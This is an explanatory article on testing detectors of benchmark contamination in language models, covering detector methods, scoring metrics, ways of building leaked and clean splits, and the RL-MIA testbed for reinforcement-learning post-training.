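# Controlled testbeds for contamination detection: public benchmarks, synthetic logic puzzles and known leaked and clean items

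## What is benchmark contamination, and how is a detector scored?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's test items or close versions of them. A contamination detector gives each test item a score, which should be higher for items that were in the training data (leaked items) than for items that were not (clean items). Testing a detector requires items whose status is already known, so researchers build testbeds. They train a model on some items, hold others back, and check whether the detector can tell the two groups apart. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-MIA, a testbed for reinforcement learning post-training, the newest of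 the main training stages.

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as overlap between the training set and the test set, written D(train) ∩ D(test) ≠ ∅. Training text often repeats a test item with small changes, so someone has to decide what counts as overlap. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a function b(x, x′), which equals 1 when two pieces of text count as the same item. An item x has leaked if the training data contain at least one x′ with b(x, x′) = 1. Deciding whether a single item has leaked is a case of membership inference, a task from privacy research, so much of the literature calls leaked items "members" and clean items "non-members".

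Much depends on the choice of b. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared sixteen open collections of mathematics training problems with six benchmarks. Exact matching found only about 7% of the overlaps that reviewers confirmed in the held-out part of the sample. A loose rule removed any problem whose numerical representation was close enough to a test item's, but of 59 sampled problems that it removed, 52 were different problems from the test items they resembled.

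### What a leak looks like, and what it does to a score

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes an item that asks for a function to flatten a nested list (turn a list that contains other lists into one plain list). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found a documented function that does exactly this. Its variable names and method differ from those in MBPP's solution, but a model that has learned this function has learned what it needs to solve the MBPP item.

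They also found verbatim copies. At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic were in the data for Olmo 3's final training stage, along with their solutions. (The developers have since fixed the error.) The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% over that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles are the likely cause. That is plausible, but without a second run that left the puzzles out, we can't rule out that the stage improved the model's reasoning anyway.

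*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates how contamination damages a score with two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key. Only the first can be expected to do as well on a new exam. Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, in which they trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies of half of an MBPP test set. Accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points on that half and by 2.4 on the other.

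The gap between the leaked and clean halves is not always so clear. In the same experiment on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, although the model had trained on only one. This is spillover, where training on some items changes the model's behaviour on similar items that never leaked. Spillover also inflates the benchmark score, and it makes leaked items harder to detect because the two halves now look alike.

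### Three training stages and their objectives

Test items can enter at any stage of training. Three stages matter here: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In pretraining, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text x₁, x₂, … the training procedure minimises

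loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. In SFT the material consists of prompts with written answers. The loss has the same form, but the sum runs only over the tokens r₁, r₂, … of the answer to a prompt q:

loss = −Σₖ log p(rₖ | q, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

Either loss falls only if the model assigns higher probability to tokens in the training text. If the probability of one token rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its contribution to the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. A test item leaked into pretraining, or a solution leaked into SFT, therefore becomes more probable under the model, and most detectors look for this increase.

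RLVR works differently. The model receives a question q and writes several answers o₁, o₂, … of its own. An automatic check gives each answer a reward R(oᵢ), for instance 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. Tao and colleagues summarise the objective as

maximise the average of f(R(oᵢ), π), over questions q in the training set and answers oᵢ from the model

where π is the model itself, seen as a policy for producing answers, and f stands for the particular algorithm's way of turning rewards into updates. This expression contains neither the probability of the question nor that of the benchmark's published solution. The question serves only as input, and the published answer enters only through the check.

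RLVR does make the model's own successful answers more probable. But those answers are not in the benchmark, and an outsider who suspects a leak does not have them. The published solution becomes more probable only if the model happens to write something like it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in its experiments, defining SFT contamination as exposure to a test question together with a stronger model's response, and RL contamination as exposure to the question together with rewards for the model's own responses.

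The ZebraLogic case shows that leaks occur at this third stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for benchmark text that concentrated on midtraining, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, but the puzzles came in later with the reinforcement learning data. In the sixteen collections that Xin audited, the most reliable rule flagged 1,314 of 1.67 million training problems. That is less than 0.1%, but the six benchmarks have only 1,949 items in total, so a small share of the training data can cover a good part of a test.

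### Five detectors from before RLVR

Researchers designed the five standard detectors for the first two stages, before RLVR became common. Four of them use the model's token probabilities, while the fifth needs only the text of the model's answers.

**Perplexity** is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the model gives the text a high probability. A detector based on perplexity flags texts with low values, but simple, predictable prose has low perplexity whether or not it was in the training data.

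**Min-K% Prob**, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues' *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens with the lowest probability (20% in the original experiments). A high average points to a leak. The premise is that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas a text from the training data will contain fewer. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unseen text made up of common words can still be mistaken for leaked text.

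**Min-K%++** accounts for how likely the other possible tokens were. Suppose a token has probability 0.2 in two different texts. In the first, no other token is as likely, while in the second, another has probability 0.7. Min-K% treats the two alike, but *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the first looks like training text, because training tends to turn the tokens it has seen into peaks of the distribution. For each token, the detector takes the log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability at that position, weighted by the model's predictions, and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the lowest k% of the results.

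**Recall** compares a text's log-likelihood with and without a prefix of other text that the model is known not to have seen. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *ReCaLL* that such a prefix lowers the likelihood of leaked texts more than that of clean ones. The score is the log-likelihood with the prefix divided by the log-likelihood without it. Both numbers are negative, so a fall from −2.0 to −2.6 gives 1.3, and a larger fall gives a higher score. The method requires text that is certainly clean, which *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) identifies as a limitation.

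**CDD**, short for contamination detection via output distribution, is the one method that needs no probabilities. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, assume that a model which has memorised an answer will keep producing nearly the same text. They generate one answer by always taking the most probable token and many more by random sampling, then count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each sample into the first answer. The score is the share of samples whose count is at most 5% of the longest sample's length. In the original setting, a score above 1% counts as a leak, so one near-copy among 50 samples is enough. Fu and colleagues point out that tasks such as multiple choice leave little room for variation, which can produce false alarms.

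None of these detectors had been firmly shown to work, even at the training stages it was made for. In tests by Fu and colleagues, detectors of this kind could do no better than guessing on pretraining data. Methods designed for RLVR are more recent. They include Self-Critique, which Tao and colleagues published with RL-MIA, and Min-kNN Distance, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) presented in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*.

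### AUC, F1 and the true positive rate

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen leaked item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three leaked items the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean items the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a leaked item with a clean one:

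| Leaked item | Against clean 0.7 | Against clean 0.3 | Against clean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.6 | lower | higher | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher | higher |

The leaked item ranks above the clean one in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

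A verdict on a particular item does require a cut-off, and F1 measures how good the verdicts are. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really leaked, with recall, the share of leaked items that the detector flagged (an ordinary statistical term, unrelated to the detector of that name):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a cut-off of 0.5, the example detector flags the items scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Two of these three items leaked, and the detector misses one other leaked item, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Flagging all six items would also give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Tao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.67 for perplexity on one set of logic puzzles, but the AUC is 0.47, so this F1 is not evidence that perplexity works as a detector there.

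F1 also depends on how the cut-off is chosen. Tao and colleagues use the Youden threshold, the cut-off that maximises the true positive rate (the share of leaked items flagged) minus the false positive rate (the share of clean items flagged). In the example, this threshold is 0.4, and F1 rises to 0.86. Finding it requires knowing which items leaked, which a user testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) tunes CDD's cut-off in this way on the evaluation items themselves, with the stated aim of giving the method every advantage.

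False alarms are the main worry for anyone who means to accuse a developer of training on a test set. The suitable measure is then the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of leaked items the detector catches when its cut-off is set to flag no more than, say, 5% of clean items. Shi and colleagues use 5%, and Xie and colleagues use a stricter 1%. In the example, the cut-off must be above 0.7 to avoid flagging any of the three clean items, and the detector then catches one leaked item in three, despite its AUC of 0.78.

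### The missing labels

All of these measures require a list of which items leaked and which did not. Outsiders have no such list for most released models. When Fu and colleagues checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024, none had disclosed its training data. Zhang, Yue and colleagues describe the same secrecy about RLVR data, and Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry under contamination for closed-weight models is often "unknown".

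Open training data helps only partly in checking whether a test item leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data, so a test item with no match may still have leaked. Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data at all, so if a detector flags half of a benchmark, outsiders can't tell how many of those flags are correct.

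## How can researchers know which items a model has seen?

Researchers have five ways to obtain items whose status they know. Each depends on an assumption, given in the last column.

| Way of making the split | Leaked items | Clean items | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date | Text older than the model's training data cutoff | Text newer than the cutoff | Old and new text look alike |
| By source | Text from a source in the training data | Text from another source | The two sources look alike |
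| Held-out part of a corpus | The part used for training | The part kept back | The division was random, and few copies sit on both sides |
| Newly written twin | An existing benchmark, if it leaked | New items that imitate it | The writers matched everything that matters |
| Random injection | A random half of a pool, added to the training data | The other half | The researcher controls the training |

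### Exchangeable splits and blind baselines

Suppose the leaked items are Wikipedia articles from 2016 and the clean items are articles from 2023. If a model's training data end in 2021, they don't cover the people and events of 2023, so the model tends to give the newer articles lower probabilities. Perplexity will then rank most of the older articles as leaked, and its AUC will be high. But the AUC could be just as high for a model trained on plenty of other text from 2016 and none of these articles, so a high AUC may only show that perplexity can separate old text from new, not that it can detect which articles were in the training data.

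An exchangeable split avoids this problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) defines a split as exchangeable when an analyst who saw only an item's text could guess its group no better than chance if no item had leaked. Any difference in detector scores between the groups must then come from training, or from luck if there are few items.

Researchers can test whether seen and unseen items are exchangeable with a blind baseline, a classifier that uses the text of the items and never queries the model. They usually train it on some of the labeled items and test it on the rest. If the items are exchangeable, its AUC stays near 0.5. If its AUC reaches 0.9, a detector's AUC of 0.85 is no evidence about what the model has seen, because a classifier can do better from the text alone.

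In Braun's ranking, only random injection meets the condition exactly. A newly written twin and the held-out part of a corpus meet it approximately, and splits by date or source don't meet it at all.

### Splits by date and by source

Splitting items by date is popular because it needs no help from the model's developer. The best-known example is WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues used to test Min-K% Prob. Its leaked items come from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its clean items from ones from after the start of 2023, so it suits any model trained between those dates.

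Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind baselines for eight published test sets and beat the best reported detector on all eight, though only narrowly on three. On WikiMIA the best detector, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% of leaked items at a false positive rate of 5%. A rule that looked only at the latest date mentioned in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words occur caught 94.7%. Five of the other sets gave these results:

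| Test set | Clean items | Measure | Best detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Papers from the month after the cutoff | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Papers from the month after the cutoff | Same | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books that joined the site later | Same | 18.8% | 55.1% |
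| LAION-MI | Image captions translated into English | Same | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Some of the giveaways are hard to foresee. The Project Gutenberg set takes all its books from the same range of publication years, 1850 to 1910. But the site changed the ending of its file links from .htm to .html between the two collections, and the preface it adds to each book contains such a link. Even without this formatting, the blind baseline identified 16.6% of leaked books at a false positive rate of 1%. In LAION-MI, the clean captions came from a translation program that never produces certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. The dataset includes only captions selected to be hard for a classifier to separate on average, but a minority were still easy to recognise.

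A shorter gap between the dates of the leaked and clean papers reduces the problem. When the leaked papers date from February 2023 and the clean ones from March, the blind baseline identifies only 2.7% of leaked papers at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for guessing. The best detector does no better, so most of its apparent success disappears too.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, since the word-based classifier learned from labelled examples and Min-K%++ did not. The date rule, however, also beat Min-K%++ without such training. Whichever method wins, once the text predicts the labels, nobody can tell how much of a detector's score comes from the model's training. The detectors may still have picked up some real trace of training, but these sets can't show whether they did. Das and colleagues recommend discarding these sets.

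Splits by source fail for the same reason. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study audits, which combine a detector's scores on many items to decide whether any of a benchmark leaked. Most of the paper concerns how many items an audit needs, but it also sets out four checks on the labels:

- A blind baseline must stay near chance.
- Clean items must get similar scores from a contaminated model and from an uncontaminated one. If they don't, there may be spillover from the leaked items.
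- The scores of leaked items, and those of clean items, must keep the same distribution when the share of leaked items changes.
- Near-duplicates, paraphrases and repeated answers to one question must count as a single item, because counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

In six of their audits, the leaked and clean items came from different corpora, with 1,600 of each. The models were two sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and one GPT-Neo model. All six audits failed the text-only check, with blind AUCs of about 0.95. They passed the other three checks and had an acceptable false-alarm rate, so they would have looked sound without the text-only check.

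### The held-out part of a published corpus

The Pile is an open text collection of about 800 gigabytes with an official test set, and the Pythia models were trained only on its training set. Researchers can therefore label items as seen or unseen for models they did not train themselves.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No detector's AUC exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob reached 0.517 with the largest model. The best detector, which subtracts a second model's loss from the loss of the model under test, reached 0.579.

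They then replaced the clean Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards and changed nothing else. With the same 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the best detector rose from 0.579 to 0.796, and that of Min-K% Prob from 0.517 to 0.719. Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 as successes, but a date split alone can produce such a figure.

Duan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the weak results on the original split is that pretraining goes through an enormous corpus only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. On other models trained for several passes over the same data, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

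The other reason is that clean items overlap with the training data. In the average clean GitHub item, 77% of the seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in the training data, so the item is clean only in a loose sense. When Duan and colleagues kept only clean items with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of Min-K% Prob on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They advise against using this filter in a benchmark because it selects the clean items that least resemble the training data, so the split is no longer exchangeable.

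Their near-chance results are for detectors that need little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs much more, because it requires training many reference models for comparison. On models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it could detect pretraining data, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. There is therefore some signal on fair splits, but much less than the date-split results had suggested.

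Even an official test part may not be exchangeable with the training part. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) gives blind AUCs, measured without using the model, for six kinds of text from the Pile. Four are about 0.5, but the AUC is 0.67 for mathematics and 0.79 for GitHub code. A detector based on the model's loss gets 0.81 on the same code, only 0.02 above the blind score. Braun, however, measured a blind accuracy of 0.49 on GitHub items from the Pile and about 0.52 on Wikipedia items (his figure for WikiMIA is 0.86). The two studies probably selected their GitHub items differently. If so, it isn't enough that a corpus passed a blind test once, and researchers should run a blind baseline on the exact items they use.

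### A newly written twin

GSM8K is a public benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems from 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. The team began with 2,108 problems and dropped any that a second person answered differently. After a further quality review, they removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

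They then tested how well the two sets matched. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

These checks are careful, but a classifier can pick up differences that people overlook, as the Project Gutenberg links show. Braun proposes running a blind baseline on GSM8K and GSM1k, which would take little effort and test the match more strictly. Zhang, Da and colleagues warn that the two sets are "not identically distributed".

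A twin also supplies only the clean labels. The GSM1k problems are clean for any model trained before they existed, but the GSM8K problems may have leaked. The pair is therefore more useful for checking whether a model's public score is inflated than for testing a detector. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference.

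A gap in accuracy also doesn't prove that the test items were in the training data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, yet it assigned fairly low probabilities to the GSM8K problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training passed on correct lines of reasoning, even if the problems themselves never appeared. A detector based on probabilities could easily miss such a leak.

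### Random injection

In random injection, researchers randomly choose half of a pool of items, add that half to the training data and keep the other half out. Because the split is random, the leaked and clean halves can't differ systematically in topic, style or difficulty. Any prior exposure to the items is also equal across the two halves, on average.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built an early injected testbed. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia text, and added ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items each. They added some sets once and others 10, 50 or 100 times.

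Their own detector works on a whole test set at a time. It checks whether the model assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders, which would suggest that it has seen the file. (They call a test set "exchangeable" when the order of its items carries no information, which is a different use of the word.) The detector found all seven sets that had been injected at least 10 times and none of the three that had been injected once. In further runs with one to seven copies, it began to work reliably at around four. Researchers can measure this threshold with injection because they choose the number of copies.

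Oren and colleagues released their models, and Braun later used two of them to test whether a detector could tell injected items from clean ones. The injected items from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, were a random subset of a public file, so the rest of the file could serve as clean items. Blind accuracy was about 0.51, as expected from a random split. Braun's detector, which looks for traces of training in the model's internal activations, found no reliable signal, even for items the model had seen 50 times. The same detector had given a positive result on WikiMIA, but Braun did not count it because blind accuracy there was high.

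Training from scratch is expensive, and Shihab and colleagues used a cheaper method to repair their audits. They randomly split a single corpus into two sets of 700 items and continued training existing models on one of the sets. Blind AUCs fell from about 0.95 to between 0.48 and 0.54, and four of the six new audits passed every check. However, a random split doesn't guarantee a sound audit, even when the text of the two sets is well matched. The other two audits, which used Pythia models and items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, reported contamination in 29% and 57% of trials on sets with no leaked items, when the intended rate was 5%.

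### Verbatim, paraphrased and altered copies

Shihab and colleagues also used injection to compare forms of leak. They continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text from the Pile, mixed with four copies of each of 200 SQuAD items, and held out another 200 SQuAD items. The injected copies took one of four forms: the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, a version with the words reordered, or the answer alone.

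They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and paired every run with a control run that had the same starting model, background text and number of steps, but no injected items. For each pair they calculated

effect = (gap between leaked and clean items after training with injection) − (the same gap after training without it)

where the gap is the difference in average detector score, in standardised units. The detector was simply the model's average loss. The mean effects over the five seeds were:

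| Form of the injected copies | Effect |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased | 0.70 |
| Word order changed | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The control runs changed one conclusion. Before the subtraction, answer-only copies seemed to have an effect of 0.19, but the control runs showed a gap of about the same size with no injection. Without them, researchers would have taken that gap as a sign of contamination.

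The ordering of the first three forms was the same with all five seeds, but it is tentative. The differences between neighbouring forms were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.094). The amount of exposure also varied, since only 138 of the 200 items had a paraphrase that passed the quality checks. The result also comes from one small model and one benchmark. If it holds more widely, testbeds with verbatim copies overstate how well detectors work on the reworded copies that are common in real training data.

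### The price of random injection

To inject items at random, researchers must control the training. Outsiders can't inject items into a released model's earlier training, so the labels they create apply only to the models they train. Cost also keeps those models small. The models that Oren and colleagues and Shihab and colleagues used for injection had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose benchmark scores people argue about.

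Developers could make this easier by holding out a random part of their training corpus. Das and colleagues point to DataComp-LM, which drew smaller pools at random from a collection of 240 trillion tokens and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. The rest of the collection can supply clean items, as long as researchers filter it exactly the same way as the training data.

Braun advises benchmark authors to set aside a random part of their items at release, and to publish that part separately or share it only on request. An auditor could later compare a model's behaviour on the public and withheld items, without having to commission a second benchmark and show that it matches the first. However, the withheld items must stay secret, and testing a closed model means sending them to its developer, as Zhang, Da and colleagues had to do with GSM1k.

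This would give auditors clean items that match the public ones, but auditors still would not know which public items had leaked. To test a detector, someone has to train a model on items they chose themselves.

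## How does the RL-MIA testbed combine public benchmarks with synthetic puzzles?

RL-MIA, short for Reinforcement Learning Membership Inference Attack, applies injection to the RLVR stage. Tao and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They chose five sources of problems whose answers a program can check: three public mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle.
2. They added some problems from each source to a larger training set and kept others out.
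3. They trained existing models on the combined set by reinforcement learning.
4. They ran detectors on the injected and withheld problems and measured how well the scores separated the two groups.

The detectors get roughly the access that an outsider might have. They can prompt the model and read its answers and token probabilities, but they can't see its internals or training data. The older detectors (Perplexity, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++) normally score the text of a benchmark item. In RL-MIA they score the model's own answer instead, because RLVR changes how the model answers and does not directly train it to predict the question.

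### The sources and their splits

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition with 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. GSM8K is the set of grade-school arithmetic problems that GSM1k imitates. In a Knights and Knaves (K&K) puzzle, some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. SAT here stands for Boolean satisfiability, not the college admission test. The solver has to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

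The appendix to the paper gives these splits:

| Source | Other training problems | Injected items | Withheld items | Occurrences of each injected item | Items in the detection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | about 46,000 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | the same 46,000 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| K&K | 950 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
| SAT | 450 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 659 | 660 | 4 | 1,319 |

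The two AIME sets share one training set, which adds 30 AIME problems to OpenR1-Math-46K, a widely used collection. K&K, SAT and GSM8K each have their own training set.

Injected items make up 0.07% of the training problems for AIME, 5% for K&K, 8% for GSM8K and 10% for SAT. Xin found that real overlaps in open training collections were below 0.1%, so the AIME part, which is also the smallest, is the most realistic in this respect.

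An injected AIME problem sits among 46,000 varied mathematics problems, while an injected K&K puzzle sits among 950 puzzles of the same kind. Training on those 950 is likely to change how the model answers every K&K puzzle, including the withheld ones. Zhang, Yue and colleagues measured this kind of spillover in a model trained on mathematics problems. They counted the three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across the model's many answers to the same question. Between training steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on problems in the training data, but it also rose from 840 to 3,476 on problems that were not. A detector has to pick up the difference between those two increases, and training on 950 similar puzzles could make that difference smaller.

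### What each source is for

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are easy to compare because they have the same format and the same number of injected items, and the models train on both in the same run. They differ mainly in age. AIME 2024 may have been in a model's pretraining data, whereas AIME 2025 came out after those data were collected.

Prior exposure to AIME 2024 can hide the effect of RLVR, even if both halves had the same exposure and the comparison between them is still fair. A model that memorised all 30 problems in pretraining may give nearly the same answer every time to each problem, whether it was withheld or injected. A detector that looks for such fixed answers would give both halves high scores, and its AUC would be near 0.5 even if it worked well on problems that were new to the model.

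This is a concern for Qwen2.5, the model family that RL-MIA uses most. Several research groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's scores on AIME and similar tests even when the rewards were random or wrong, though such rewards seldom helped Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes these results to contamination and concludes that pretraining on huge amounts of web text left Qwen2.5 vulnerable to it on widely used benchmarks.

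The other main model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, came out in February 2024, around the time of that year's AIME, so its pretraining data are very unlikely to include the 2024 or 2025 problems. If a detector did worse on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5, but equally well on both with DeepSeek-Math, prior exposure would be a good explanation. But with only 30 items per year, the gap would have to be large to be convincing.

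The synthetic puzzles are meant to rule out prior exposure. A program can generate new ones at any time, so Tao and colleagues argue that any sign of training on them must come from the RLVR stage. GSM8K is well known to have leaked into pretraining data, so they use it in a separate analysis of models that may have been trained on the same items in both pretraining and RLVR.

Neither kind of source would be enough alone. If a detector did well only on puzzles, we wouldn't know whether it could find an ordinary competition problem in a large mixed training set. If it failed only on AIME 2024, the cause could be either the detector or the model's earlier training. If a detector does well on both the puzzles and AIME 2025, its success doesn't depend on one style of problem, and prior exposure is unlikely to explain it.

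A difference in detection results between AIME and the puzzles is harder to interpret, because the two parts differ in prior exposure and also in difficulty, share of injected items, number of occurrences and the rest of the training data. Any of these could make leaks easier to find in one part than in the other. A cleaner design would inject old benchmark items and new puzzles into the same training set at the same rate.

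For AIME, the paper reports that half of the problems were injected, but not how that half was chosen. AIME consists of two exams of 15 problems each, so injecting one exam and withholding the other would match that proportion without being random. The paper also doesn't report a search for copies of the withheld problems among the 46,000 other problems. A large collection of competition mathematics could easily contain some AIME 2024 problems, and any withheld problem that appears there is not clean.

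### Models and training

The models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and not every model trains on every source:

| Model | Sources | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, K&K, SAT | Not named |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, K&K, SAT | Not named |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | Not named |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | K&K, SAT | Not named |
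| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | K&K | PPO, GRPO and DAPO, in separate runs |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | PPO |

Qwen2.5-7B-Math has no puzzle results because its training on the puzzles was unstable. Tao and colleagues attribute the instability to the model being a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

The three algorithms differ mainly in how they turn rewards into updates. PPO trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that do better than the estimate. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead, so it needs no second model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, which encourages the model to explore. The paper doesn't name the algorithm used for the larger models, but it uses GRPO as its example when explaining the training objective.

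In the main runs, each batch has 128 questions, and the model writes eight answers to each. An AIME problem injected twice therefore produces 16 answers over all of training, and a puzzle injected three times produces 24. Answers can be up to 4,096 tokens long, or 3,072 for DeepSeek-Math, which can handle only 4,096 tokens in total. The learning rate is 10⁻⁶.

Many reinforcement learning set-ups include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. RL-MIA omits this penalty and uses only a small bonus for keeping the token probabilities spread out. The model's answers can therefore narrow quite freely, and the RLVR detectors rely on this narrowing. Contamination might be harder to detect in a model trained with a strong penalty.

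### An injected item may teach the model nothing

In pretraining, every text in the training data changes the model at least slightly. In RLVR, a question can pass through training with almost no effect. GRPO shows why. It gives each of the eight answers an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

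Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model shifts towards the correct answers. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The item still counts as leaked because it was in the training data, even though the model learned nothing from its rewards.

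This could affect much of the AIME part. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), which studies a detector based on the model's internal activations, tested several 7-billion-parameter models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. None solved more than one problem, even with five attempts at each. If RL-MIA's models did as badly on the earlier exams, they would have produced only wrong answers to most of the 15 injected problems from each year. A detector that missed those problems would count as having failed, even though there was almost nothing to detect.

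Researchers could avoid the problem by testing the model first and using only items that it solves sometimes but not always. Most of the injected items should then produce an update.

The drawback is that the filtered items would no longer be typical of a leaked benchmark, which usually includes some problems that are too easy for the model and some that are too hard. A filtered testbed would show whether a detector can recognise items that the model has learned from. RL-MIA comes closer to testing whether an item was in the training data at all, which is what a benchmark's users care about. Reporting both AUCs for the same model would be useful, and would only require recording how many of the eight answers to each injected item were correct during training, then calculating the AUC separately for the items with mixed results.

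### Which puzzles were leaked?

The paper describes the puzzle splits in two ways that don't match. In the main text, Tao and colleagues write that they "use the provided training portions to form the contaminated split" and that they generated additional puzzles to serve as clean items, which would mean the leaked K&K puzzles come from the ordinary training set. In the appendix, the leaked K&K puzzles are 50 items from the test set, which they injected alongside 950 training puzzles. For SAT, they injected 50 test puzzles alongside 450 training puzzles. The appendix to the first version, from October 2025, has the same figures.

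The appendix is probably more accurate than the main text, because it is more specific, its numbers add up, and it fits the paper's general description of RL-MIA as injecting test samples into a larger training set. The main text may be using "training portions" loosely to mean all the puzzles the model trained on.

The labels are correct under either account as long as the clean puzzles were new, because the model trained on all 1,000 K&K puzzles and so puzzles from both groups had leaked. But the choice of group could still affect the results.

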